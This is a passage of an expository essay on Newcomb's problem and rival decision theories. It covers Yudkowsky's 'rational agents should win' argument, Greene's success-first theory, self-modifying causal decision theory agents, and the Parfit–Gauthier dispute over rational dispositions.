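Irene also objects that nobody assigned Rachel her type. If Rachel is free to refuse on Monday, it seems to be up to her whether she is someone who refuses. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019), a one-boxer makes this complaint, saying that she creates her own opportunities by deciding to one-box. The two-boxer answers that the predictor could have made all his predictions before the game began. Greene thinks that the two sides are running different experiments. One compares acts while holding the deposit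 fixed, and accepting the bill then always earns $1,000 more. The other compares the ways of deciding that people bring with them and lets the psychologist respond to those, so a way of deciding that leads people to refuse earns the million.

Joyce counts Irene's type among the circumstances in which she chose, as he might count having a rich uncle. But a rich uncle would have left her the money whether or not she later refused the bill, while the psychologist paid her only because he expected her to refuse it. Yudkowsky attacks the reply on this point in the essay on Read the Sequences. He says that Rachel envies Irene nothing except her choice, and that Rachel should therefore have made the same choice.

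## Winning as the meaning of rationality: Yudkowsky's essay of 2008

Yudkowsky attacked Joyce's reply in "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality". He published the essay on 31 January 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2012 repost for people reading his old writing in order. It first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about how to reason well. *Decisions* (2008), written by another blogger, took the puzzle from there that June. Yudkowsky, who was not an academic philosopher, came to decision theory because he wanted to know how a self-modifying AI should choose.

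Yudkowsky opens with the old taunt and has the two-boxer reply that Omega (his name for the predictor) rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about that. Gibbard and Harper drew the same moral and Lewis endorsed it, but Yudkowsky names none of them. He also doesn't discuss Lewis's conclusion that neither side can refute the other by its own standards. The only causal theorist he quotes is Joyce. He says he has worked out a decision theory that takes one box, but that he writes too slowly to publish it. Instead he gives his reasons for wanting such a theory, and the first is that "Rational agents should WIN."

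Yudkowsky doesn't mean that rational agents should be selfish. If you care about other people, winning means making them happy, and if you care about the world a million years from now, it means making that world go well.

Yudkowsky distinguishes causal theorists who think that two-boxers are doing their best to win from people who concede that the reasonable choice predictably loses and still call it reasonable. The second attitude annoys him more, but many decision theorists hold a version of both views. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it "standard lore" that being irrational would sometimes make you better off. For example, someone known to defy blackmailers even at ruinous cost to himself won't receive many threats. That doesn't commit Schwarz to saying that the irrational *act* is ever the better one.

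### Starting with the people who have the money

Yudkowsky wants to reverse the order in which decision theorists work. They start with an idea of what a reasonable choice is, then see how well reasonable people do. He would first find out who ends up rich, then work out what kind of agent tends to get rich, and decide from that what is reasonable. He suspects that we call a decision reasonable merely because it fits the way of thinking we currently approve of, which he calls a "ritual of cognition".

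The goal is not open to revision in this way. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, who held that if there is no upper limit to how much you can value an outcome, someone could offer you an infinite series of bets that you would accept and that would together guarantee you a loss. McGee concluded that our utilities must have a limit. Yudkowsky replies that he wants to live forever. For any finite number of years, he would prefer an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years to an 80.0001% chance of living that finite number. He takes this to mean that his utilities have no limit. If a theory of rational betting can't handle this preference, he would reject the theory. Changing the preference would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that two-boxing looks good.

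Taken literally, though, his method gives bad advice about chewing gum. In Yudkowsky's own example, about 85% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with about 15% of people who don't. Someone who looked first at who survives would conclude that chewing is unreasonable, which is the conclusion the example warns against. To learn from the winners, we first have to know which of their advantages came from their choices, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.

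Causal theorists say they are trying to win too. They take both boxes because leaving $1,000 behind can't make them richer. Yudkowsky warns against any argument that defines the winner as someone other than the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". He says that if the task were to decide whether to jump off a cliff, nobody should complain that the people who refused to jump had an unfair advantage. A causal theorist agrees about the cliff, because refusing to jump is what keeps those people alive, but she denies that leaving the $1,000 puts a million dollars in the box. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, concludes that in the long run rational choice goes with creating wealth rather than with having it, since a two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor gave her and a one-boxer adds nothing.

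### Does Omega reward irrationality?

Yudkowsky answers the charge that Omega favors irrational people by arguing that Omega doesn't care how anyone reasons. He imagines a being that rewards people who have a certain gene, whatever they choose. He imagines another that rewards people who describe their options in English and pick the last one in alphabetical order, but gives nothing to anyone who picks the same option for a different reason. These beings would favor people for their genes or their way of reasoning. Omega puts the million in the box for everyone it expects to take one box, whether they do so because of evidential decision theory or for some unrelated reason.

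Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated this answer in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), writing that Newcomb's problem doesn't punish rational agents and that "it punishes two-boxers". They accept that if "alphabetical decision theory" does well in a problem designed to reward it, we can dismiss its success as a reward for irrationality, because the theory gives bad advice in most other situations. But they argue that if the only complaint against a new theory is that it takes one box, dismissing its success in this way begs the question. Yudkowsky and others later used the idea that only the decision should matter to define a fair problem.

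Greene, a philosopher who sympathizes with one-boxers, agrees that Omega doesn't pay for irrationality as such. But he thinks Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis, were making a more modest claim, that the predictor pays people it expects to take one box and that taking one box happens to be irrational. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't refute this claim.

In Lewis's coffee example, a wealthy woman pays everyone she expects to buy the more expensive tin, whatever their reasons. As long as nobody knows about her scheme, buying that tin is still a mistake. So a choice doesn't become sensible because someone rewards it without regard to the reasoning behind it. The one-boxer has to add that people who play Omega's game can foresee the money. The argument then depends again on the repaired premise that a choice is rational if, on your evidence, it goes with better results, which causal theorists reject.

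Greene says that people who think rationality depends on what your act brings about should accept that rational agents end up worse off in these problems, and stop trying to make this easier to accept by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

### Envy

Part of Yudkowsky's definition of rationality is "that you never end up envying someone else's mere choices." You may envy someone's genes, if Omega rewards genes or if the genes make her more cheerful. But if you envy only her choice, he says, you should "do the act you envy" rather than claim to be more rational than she is, because you could have made the same choice.

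This principle handles the gum case better than comparing survival rates. Someone with the abscess gene may well envy a person without it, but she has no reason to envy that person for not chewing gum, because giving up gum would worsen her own chances.

Yudkowsky uses the principle against Rachel, who accepted the psychologist's $1,000 and wishes she were like Irene, who refused it. But suppose again the psychologist makes his offer to 1,000 people, half of whom refuse, and he is right about 90% of each half. If Rachel envied Irene's choice alone, as Yudkowsky says she does, she would also have to envy the 50 people who refused and got nothing. She wants instead to be one of the 500 people the psychologist expected to refuse.

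With a psychologist who is right 51% of the time, 245 of the 500 people who made Irene's choice get nothing. Refusing the $1,000 still has the higher V, by $19,000, but it would be strange to say that Rachel envies people for refusing when almost half of them got nothing. Yudkowsky's Omega has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far, so everyone seen to make Irene's choice has received the million. The principle is most persuasive in this case.

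Yudkowsky also shifts his wording, first saying that Rachel envies only the choice and then, just afterward, that she wishes for "a disposition to choose differently". Joyce would agree with the second description, but they disagree about whether Rachel can still acquire the disposition on Monday by refusing the money. Yudkowsky thinks she can, because her decision can be whatever she likes. Joyce thinks that the disposition that mattered was the one she had on Friday, and that refusing now would only lose her $1,000.

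Causal theorists don't accept regret as a test of rationality either. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) is about problems in which the agent knows she will regret whatever she does. Joyce holds that she can still choose rationally, and that to do so she only has to maximize U, using beliefs that accurately reflect her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

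Yudkowsky also tries to make two-boxers uncomfortable by asking whether they would spend an extra hour thinking if they were confident it would convince them that taking one box was rational. He expects them to say yes, because they would then take one box and find it full of money. He points out that this would be an odd use of reasoning, which is supposed to find the best choice, not support one already picked. But a consistent causal theorist would say no, because once Omega has made its prediction, being convinced would only lose her $1,000. She would gladly have spent the hour before Omega examined her, because that would have bound her in advance to one-boxing.

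### Raising the stakes

Yudkowsky suspects that some people take both boxes only because the money isn't real to them. He asks what you would do if your daughter had a disease that kills 90% of patients. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He also asks what you would do if an asteroid were heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works.

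Suppose that Omega is right 90% of the time, that you can give your daughter both serums, and that they work independently. (I leave out her 10% chance of recovering untreated.) Parents who take only the opaque box can expect a cure 85.5% of the time, compared with 27.6% for parents who take both boxes. The taunt is much harder to dismiss when the children of two-boxers die more often than those of one-boxers.

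But the dominance argument doesn't depend on the stakes. If the opaque box holds the better serum, taking both boxes raises your daughter's chance of a cure from 95% to 96%. If the box is empty, taking both raises her chance from zero to 20%. A causal theorist who thinks the box is probably empty will say that a parent who leaves the weaker serum behind is giving up the child's only real hope.

The example also changes the ratio between the prizes, not just the stakes. In the original problem, the visible prize is a thousandth of the hidden one, but here a 20% chance of a cure is more than a fifth of a 95% chance. For one-boxing to have the higher V, the predictor has to be right about 56% of the time with the cure and about 53% with the asteroid, compared with 50.05% with the money. Someone who doubts that Omega can predict people therefore has more reason to take both boxes in these cases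 than in the original.

One commenter on the essay reacted this way. He wrote that without proof that Omega was reliable, he would be *less* likely to take one box if the world were at stake. He would risk $1,000 to find out whether Omega could do what it claimed, but not a thousand lives. The serum example may persuade people who already half believe in one-boxing, but it can make a doubter more likely to take both boxes.

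### "Rationality" as a label

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky writes that "rationality" is "just the label I use for my beliefs about the winning Way". At present the label refers to Bayesian methods, by which he means revising beliefs according to the probability calculus and then choosing the act with the highest expected utility. If this approach ever earned systematically less on some problem than a better alternative "in virtue of its mere decisions", he would give it up. He notes that nobody can define rationality both as winning and as Bayesian decision theory, and he regards it as a discovery that the two coincide.

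This makes Yudkowsky's position open to correction, because he has said what would change his mind. But his definition of "rational" can't persuade a two-boxer, because she can accept it and still ask which boxes she ought to take.

"Winning" also has two meanings here. It can mean ending up with more money than people who chose differently, as one-boxers do, or ending up with more than you would have had if you had chosen differently, as two-boxers do. Schwarz, who thinks that two-boxing is rational, makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's later claim that their theory outperforms CDT. He says that whether it does depends partly on how you measure success.

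Some people in Yudkowsky's own circles share the worry. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who also write about how powerful AI systems might behave, describe a widespread feeling in their community that you can choose between CDT, EDT and newer theories by picking the one that wins. They think "winning" or "good performance" offers very little guidance.

Yudkowsky writes that the essay "is not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory", and that a real one would take a book or doctoral thesis, which he had no time to write. He was aware of the usual complaint that one-boxing is easy to defend in words, but that it is hard to produce a precise theory that recommends it without giving absurd advice elsewhere. In a 2015 note on Read the Sequences, he says that he has since written the book-length version, *Timeless Decision Theory*.

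### The clarification of 2009

Fourteen months later, Yudkowsky thought he might have to drop the slogan. He posted *Rationality is Systematized Winning* on the website LessWrong on 3 April 2009. Readers had come to know the slogan as "Rationalists should win", and some seemed to think that calling themselves rationalists would immediately make them invincible and get them whatever they wanted, without effort and despite any disadvantages. The change from "rational agents" to "rationalists" can't have helped, because an ideal agent in a thought experiment never loses anything through bad reasoning, but a person who reads a blog about reasoning can still be poor, ill or unlucky.

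Yudkowsky explained that he had been objecting to an excuse. He feared that a person who had learned the approved way of thinking would cling to it while losing repeatedly, and take comfort in having been reasonable in an unfair universe. He argued that if you fail to get the right answer, it is no use protesting that you acted properly, and that if people you call irrational are beating you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you think is rational. He offered "Rationality is systematized winning" as one possible replacement, and invited readers to suggest a better one.

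The word "systematized" rules out winning by luck. One commenter said that an agent should be judged by the performance it can expect given what it knows, whatever happens. If you pay $10 for a bet that returns $30 when a fair coin lands heads, you have chosen well, even if the coin lands tails.

The new wording doesn't answer the causal theorists, however, because they have always accepted that two-boxers lose systematically and predictably.

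### Greene's success-first decision theory

Preston Greene has given the fullest academic defense of the idea that we should judge a way of deciding by its results. His doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), examines how standard decision theory makes agents privilege the moment at which they decide, and "Success-First Decision Theories" sets out the positive case. The idea has a longer history in philosophy than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. David Gauthier defended a version of it in 1986, as did Edward McClennen in 1990. Christopher Meacham wrote in 2010 that if we expect people who use one decision theory to be generally richer than people who use another, we have at least a prima facie reason to prefer the first theory.

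Greene compares decision theorists to drug developers. In this comparison, theorists invent ways of making decisions and then test how well each one brings about what people value. Most decision theorists justify a theory by deriving it from axioms that seem obvious, but Greene wants to get the results first and look for the principles afterward.

He takes the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory neither answer is better, so they should pick at random, and they will match half the time. Real people mostly say "heads". If 80% do, two strangers will match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find for a game like this is a rational rule, however they justify it.

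Treating decision theory as an experimental science is difficult because what you should do depends on what you believe, while an experiment measures what actually happens. In his original story, Nozick says only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine how much money anyone will make. Greene's solution is to describe all the agent's beliefs that bear on the choice, imagine a situation in which they are accurate, and work out the average result there. He points out that everyone who says one-boxers end up richer has already done this without noticing.

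This is how Greene reaches his view that one-boxers and two-boxers are running different experiments. He thinks V and U are a distraction, and the real disagreement is over what to vary and what to hold fixed. He uses a medical case about smoking, which has the same structure as the gum case.

| What you compare | What you hold fixed | Newcomb's problem | Gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by their effects | The prediction and the gene | Take both boxes | Chew |
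| Acts, by the average result of people who do them | Only things that the act gives you no evidence about | Take one box | Don't chew, unless the tickle defence works |
| Decision theories, by their effects | The gene, but not the prediction | Take one box | Chew |

The last row gives the pair of answers Yudkowsky wanted and the control his method lacked. Your way of deciding affects what the predictor expects of you, but not which genes you have. Suppose we teach one group a theory that leads them to chew gum and another a theory that leads them not to, and half of each group carries the gene. Then 48.5% of the group that chews die, compared with 55% of the other group.

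Greene argues that we should compare decision theories rather than acts. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all keep you from getting what you want, but Greene thinks it would be odd if being rational were one more handicap. If everyone had the same goals, luck, beliefs and abilities, we would expect the people who did best to be the most rational. Comparing acts makes rationality a handicap in Newcomb's problem, and Greene notes that this can happen even without a predictor.

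One such case is called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, and Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden. Eating any one slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she does better to eat it. If she reasons this way about every slice, she eats them all and loses Eden.

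A causal theorist can still refuse the comparison. Greene admits that testing acts is better in some contexts, and he ultimately justifies his view by claiming that decision theories are the right thing to test. Someone who thinks a choice is rational because of what it brings about will say that we should test the choice. She can also deny that her rationality is a handicap, for the reasons Lewis and Joyce gave. Greene has made progress by showing that one-boxers needn't give up causal reasoning, but the disagreement Lewis described continues, now over whether to test choices or decision theories.

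Greene's argument also covers fewer cases than Yudkowsky's essay, which makes no exception for predictions made before you were born. Your way of deciding can't have affected such a prediction, so Greene says a test of this case would be evidence about whatever produced you, not about how rationally you decide.

Greene also doesn't think that anyone had yet found a satisfactory success-first theory. Gauthier's rule is that you should carry out a plan if following it had the highest expected utility at some earlier time, but he doesn't say which time. Before the prediction, the best plan is to take one box, and after it, the best plan is to take both. McClennen says that you should carry out plans you resolved to follow. In the usual story, you hear about the predictor only after he has made his prediction, so you had no earlier chance to resolve to take one box, and you take both.

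Meacham's agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it had any evidence, so it needs no warning. But to get the gum case right, it has to evaluate plans by their effects, and a plan to take one box helps only if the prediction is still to come. An agent without any evidence can hardly say how likely that is. If the chance is below about one in a thousand, the expected gain from the million is less than the $1,000 given up, and the agent plans to take both boxes. Greene thought that functional decision theory, which Soares, Yudkowsky and Ben Levinstein were then developing, might avoid this problem, because it asks what follows from the output of the agent's decision procedure and doesn't depend on causation or time.

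## Self-modification and the wish to have a different decision rule

Greene compares ways of deciding from the outside, as a drug developer compares treatments. An AI that can edit its own program could compare ways of deciding for its own use and change its program accordingly. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that a causal decision theorist who could rewrite her own way of deciding would abandon causal decision theory, and that this counts against the theory.

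### Binding yourself before the prediction

Causal and evidential theorists agree that if you hear of Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined you, you should bind yourself to taking one box. Philosophers call this precommitment. It is rational by the causal theorist's own standard, because the predictor will notice that you are bound and will fill the box as a result. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers earn $799,000 more on average, so a causal theorist should pay up to that much for a reliable way to bind herself.

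People have few reliable ways to bind their future choices. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a causal agent who pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the transparent box behind. Yudkowsky imagines that humans, surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies, have evolved the ability to make resolutions they can't reconsider. A program that can rewrite its own code doesn't need threats or willpower. It can easily add an exception for Newcomb's problem to its decision rule, and it will follow the new rule when it faces the choice. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* concludes more generally that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it.

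### Dynamic consistency and reflective consistency

The agent who hired the gunman will regret it. If someone unexpectedly offers, after the prediction, to send him away for another $100, she will accept, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. She then takes both boxes and, if the opaque box is empty, keeps $800, which is $200 less than if she had never hired him.

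Arbital calls this a dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if her preferences about a choice don't reverse over time when she has learned nothing that bears on it. The standard example of a reversal comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose you have these preferences, and a die roll at noon gives you a 34% chance of staying in a game. If you stay in, a switch determines whether you get the certain $2,400 or the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon you will pay a penny to move the switch from the $2,400 to the gamble. If you stay in after the roll, you will pay another penny to move it back, which leaves you two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

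A causal theorist can deny that she is like this. She has preferred $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 all along, and $1,000 to nothing. She binds herself to influence the predictor, not to guard against a change in her own tastes. Yudkowsky gives her a good parallel from Edward McClennen, a game in which Row moves first and Column moves second.

| (Row's payoff, Column's payoff) | Column holds back | Column grabs |
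|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column does better by grabbing. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome of trust and restraint, where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. Column would give up as much as one unit for a device that stopped him from grabbing, provided Row could see it. His preferences never change, and he wants to be bound only because Row would know about it.

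According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT whose book Schwarz reviewed, has another argument for this charge. He argues that whatever supports the rule "don't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off" also supports a similar rule for sequences of choices, and that CDT appears to violate such rules. An agent who hires the gunman and then dismisses him seems to violate one, since doing neither would have saved her $200. But the example works only if the chance to dismiss him is a surprise, because an agent who expected it would know that he couldn't bind her, and she wouldn't hire him.

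Yudkowsky responds with a different test, in which the timing of a decision doesn't matter if the outcome is the same either way, as it is in Newcomb's problem. People who resolved last week to take one box do as well as people who decide to on the spot. So a causal theorist who pays to decide early is paying for something others get free. She will answer that resolving early causes the million to be there, whereas deciding on the spot does not. Yudkowsky admits that at this point his argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement".

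He thinks an evidential theorist would have to make an equally unconvincing excuse in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000. You then choose an ice cream, and anyone who chooses vanilla gets $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. Before drinking, an evidential theorist would bind herself to vanilla, because a choice made in advance is no evidence about which soda she will get. Her expected payoff is then $501,000 for vanilla and $500,000 for chocolate. After drinking, her expected payoff given her choice is $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla, so she eats chocolate. She could say that the choice gives different evidence at different times,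 much as the causal theorist says that it has different effects.

Yudkowsky defines a broader property to avoid arguing over which differences count. A way of deciding is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. The agent may be an AI that can rewrite itself, or a person who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes her future self would decide differently. The converse doesn't hold, so a causal theorist can maintain that her preferences never reverse and still be reflectively inconsistent.

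Envying someone's circumstances, such as her genes, doesn't count as wanting a different decision rule. Yudkowsky also sets aside the agent who would turn down any sum to avoid acting irrationally. Isaac Asimov said that he would take only the *transparent* box, presumably to show what he thought of the offer. Such an agent would never want to change her reasoning, but that is because she places enormous value on the reasoning itself. Yudkowsky thinks causal theorists should concede as a plain fact that an agent who cares only about the money would want a different rule.

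### What a causal program would turn itself into

That concession doesn't settle which rule she would want. Suppose a program following CDT becomes able to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and knows it will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. The predictor scans its code at 8 a.m. and is right 90% of the time. The program compares leaving its code alone with rewriting it to take one box.

- Leave the code alone: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000
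- Rewrite it: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

These figures match the values of V in the original problem, but here they are values of U. This is because the scan comes after the rewrite, so the rewrite causally affects what the predictor finds.

Now suppose the predictor scanned the code at six. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the program does at seven can change p.

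- Leave the code alone: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000
- Rewrite it: p × $1,000,000

Rewriting loses $1,000 whatever p is. This is the usual argument for taking both boxes, moved back two hours.

The program can get the better result in both cases by writing a successor that takes one box if the predictor learned about it after seven and both boxes if the predictor learned about it before. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) states the general rule that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself at a certain moment will choose to follow from then on whatever plan has the best causal consequences as judged from that moment. It will then do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins later, but will still do badly in those that began earlier.

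Arbital calls the new program "Son-of-CDT". Strictly, its choice depends on whether the rewrite affected the prediction, not on when the prediction was made. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that the successor takes both boxes if the predictor examines the original program and works out what kind of successor it will write. It also takes both boxes if the predictor reads an old copy of the original code a year after the rewrite. Any further agents the successor builds inherit this rule, so an AI several generations on would still treat predictions differently depending on whether its first ancestor's rewrite affected them.

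Soares and Fallenstein show the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the program calculates that it will get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If it misses this chance and each copy can rewrite itself only after the copying, each treats the other's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both copies keep their code and defect, and each gets 1.

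This limits one of Yudkowsky's claims. His ideal agent, Gloria, works out which sort of decision leads to the best results, given that others respond to the sort of decisions she makes, and then decides that way. She takes one box. Another of his agents, Reena, is a causal agent who can make binding resolutions. Reena expects to meet predictors without warning, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem of this kind. In doing so, he says, she "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

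She would do so only if every predictor examined her after she made the resolution. Suppose Reena makes it on Monday morning, just before Joyce's psychologist offers her $1,000, and he made his prediction on Friday. By Reena's reckoning, resolving to refuse the money would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so she will exclude this case from her resolution. She now follows "son of CDT", which differs from Gloria's rule whenever the prediction came before the resolution. The psychologist can foresee this too, so agents like Reena earn far less from him, on average, than agents like Gloria. One-boxers can therefore object to son of CDT, as they did to CDT, that its followers don't end up rich.

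Reena might still adopt Gloria's rule wholesale if she had no narrower rule to choose from. Suppose she expects to meet one 90% predictor, and r is the chance that he will examine her after she resolves to follow the rule. The resolution gains her $799,000 on average if he does and costs her $1,000 if he doesn't, so she should make it if r is above one in 800. This fits the more careful claim in Yudkowsky's abstract that a causal agent who has to choose between staying as it is and imitating his theory will imitate it on a large class of problems. He also allowed that a causal agent might prefer "some third algorithm" both to its present rule and to the same rule with an exception for Newcomb's problem, and Son of CDT is such an algorithm.

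The arithmetic for a single problem is secure, but the general description of the successor is less certain. Arbital presents that description as what logical decision theorists (its name for people who favor theories like Yudkowsky's) think the algorithm turns out to be. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for computing the expected utility of whole decision algorithms.

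### Blackmail with a stolen copy

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the weakness could be expensive for an AI, because anyone with a copy of its original code can set up a problem that began before the rewrite. If the AI lost only a few thousand dollars to predictors from before its time, the weakness might not matter much.

In one thought experiment, a rich AI trades on the stock market, and a researcher can perfectly predict any program whose code he has. He has the AI's code and has written a virus that will cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT program compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it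 against a program that was going to refuse.

A CDT program that foresaw the blackmail could rewrite itself to refuse, and would do so if it could act before the researcher got its code. In the version called Retro Blackmail, he already has the original code, but the program can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. The program reasons that his decision depends on what he concludes from his copy, which it can't affect. If he has concluded that it will pay, he will release the virus, and refusing would lose the program an extra $50 million. If he has concluded that it won't pay, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite makes no difference. So rewriting can only hurt, and the program leaves itself open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, on some ways of modeling the case, the program would pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

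They tell this story to answer the objection that an intelligent AI could repair its own decision theory, so programmers needn't worry about it. They reply that a CDT program would make some repairs and resist others. A two-boxer can say that the program is right to resist, because given what the researcher has already concluded, refusing to pay only makes things worse. Neither side can therefore use the case to persuade the other. But two-boxers can agree with one-boxers about what to program. Programmers choose the code before anyone reads it, so their choice has a causal effect on what its readers will predict. If they expect predictors or blackmailers to study the code, they have a causal reason to write a program that won't follow CDT. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about a program that will play against its own copy.

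### Paying the driver

A causal theorist can accept all of this. Like Joyce's Rachel, she can wish she were the one-boxing type and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Whether that position is defensible depends on an older dispute between the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit and David Gauthier.

In Parfit's best-known case, your car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver nearby is a stranger, and you promise him a large reward if he takes you home, where your money is. You can't lie convincingly, because a blush or your tone of voice gives you away. You never do anything that you know will be worse for you. Paying him once you were home would be worse for you, so you know you wouldn't do it. The driver sees this in your face and leaves you there. It would have been better for you to be someone who keeps promises even when that is worse for them.

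Suppose, as Arbital does, that you value your life at $1,000,000 and the driver wants $1,000. If he judges 90% of people correctly, someone who would pay can expect 0.9 × $999,000, or $899,100, and someone who wouldn't pay can expect $100,000. Once you are in town, paying costs you $1,000 and gets you nothing. This time, EDT doesn't help. An evidential theorist who has reached town already knows that the driver picked her up, so if she refuses to pay, she learns only that he made a mistake. She therefore keeps the money, and a driver who can predict this won't pick her up.

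Gauthier and Parfit both think that you should become trustworthy if you can, but they disagree about whether it is then rational to pay the driver. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier holds that you should choose your dispositions for the good they do you, and that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition chosen in this way. He wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational even when breaking them would benefit you. People who intend to cheat can't always hide it, so others leave them out of profitable agreements, which makes a disposition to keep agreements worth having. On this view, it is rational to pay the driver.

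Parfit replies that you can have good reason to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill your children one by one unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing you take it, knows that threats are useless. While the drug lasts, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them, and beat your children because you love them. Taking the drug was rational, but Gauthier's rule implies that burning the manuscripts was rational too, because it came from a disposition that was good for you to have. Gauthier tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that your crazy acts convinced the robber, but in Parfit's example seeing you take the drug is enough to convince him.

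### The Fatal Threat

Parfit's most damaging case has two people stranded on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to try to enslave the other. The other successfully protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, whatever the cost. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

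Under Gauthier's original rule, it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably expected it to make your life go better, even if that means refusing to hand over the coconut and dying. Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved." He later required that you still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better, and the bomb removes that reason. Parfit then adds that ignoring threats had once saved your life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so handing over the coconut would no longer make you a slave. Your disposition has still been good for you on the whole, so under the revised rule it is rational to refuse and die.

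Gauthier could retreat further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes your life go better. That rule saves you on the island, but it also applies to promises. In the table, the hitchhiker becomes trustworthy in the desert, in time to be rescued.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | Pay the driver in town? | Refuse the coconut, if ignoring threats has done you no good overall? | Refuse the coconut, if ignoring threats once saved your life? |
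|---|---|---|---|
| you reasonably expected to gain when you acquired it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| you can still believe that acquiring it made your life go better overall | Yes | No | Yes |
| having it *now* makes your life go better | No | No | No |

Parfit concludes that any version of Gauthier's view strong enough to make you keep a promise against your interests, after you have had the benefit, also makes you die for the coconut in some version of the story. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Someone who bound herself to one box before the scan should take one box by the first two rules, but by the last she should try to lose the disposition and take both.

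Gauthier might have liked a disposition with an exception, such as ignoring threats unless ignoring them would be disastrous. But he pointed out that any qualification may make a disposition less valuable to have in advance. For example, a bomber who knew you would give in to disastrous threats would make them.

### Does a rule condemn itself by recommending another?

Gauthier also argued for his view more directly. He began from the ordinary view that an act is rational if it is best for you, added that believing his view instead would be better for you, and concluded that his view is true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan showed that this argument fails whether or not the ordinary view is true. If it is true, Gauthier's conflicting view is false. If it is false, what it implies you should believe doesn't matter.

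Kagan's objection also applies to an argument from self-modification. If CDT is correct, taking both boxes is rational, even though CDT recommends installing a successor that will take one. If CDT is mistaken, its recommendation of the successor is no evidence for the successor's decision rule. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that you can act rationally only if your name is Bertie and you are wearing a pink bow tie. It might be wise to acquire the belief, but that wouldn't make it true. Gauthier granted that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

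One-boxers can avoid Kagan's objection if they don't treat the successor as something CDT has proved correct. Arbital argues that the causal theorist needs one account of which choices are rational and another of the complicated rule that a rational agent would force on her future self. If an agent would be content to keep her theory, one account is enough. Arbital acknowledges that this is a reason to prefer such a theory, but not a decisive one. An agent who always chose the first option in alphabetical order would also keep her rule, since "alphabetical decision theory" comes before every rival in the alphabet.

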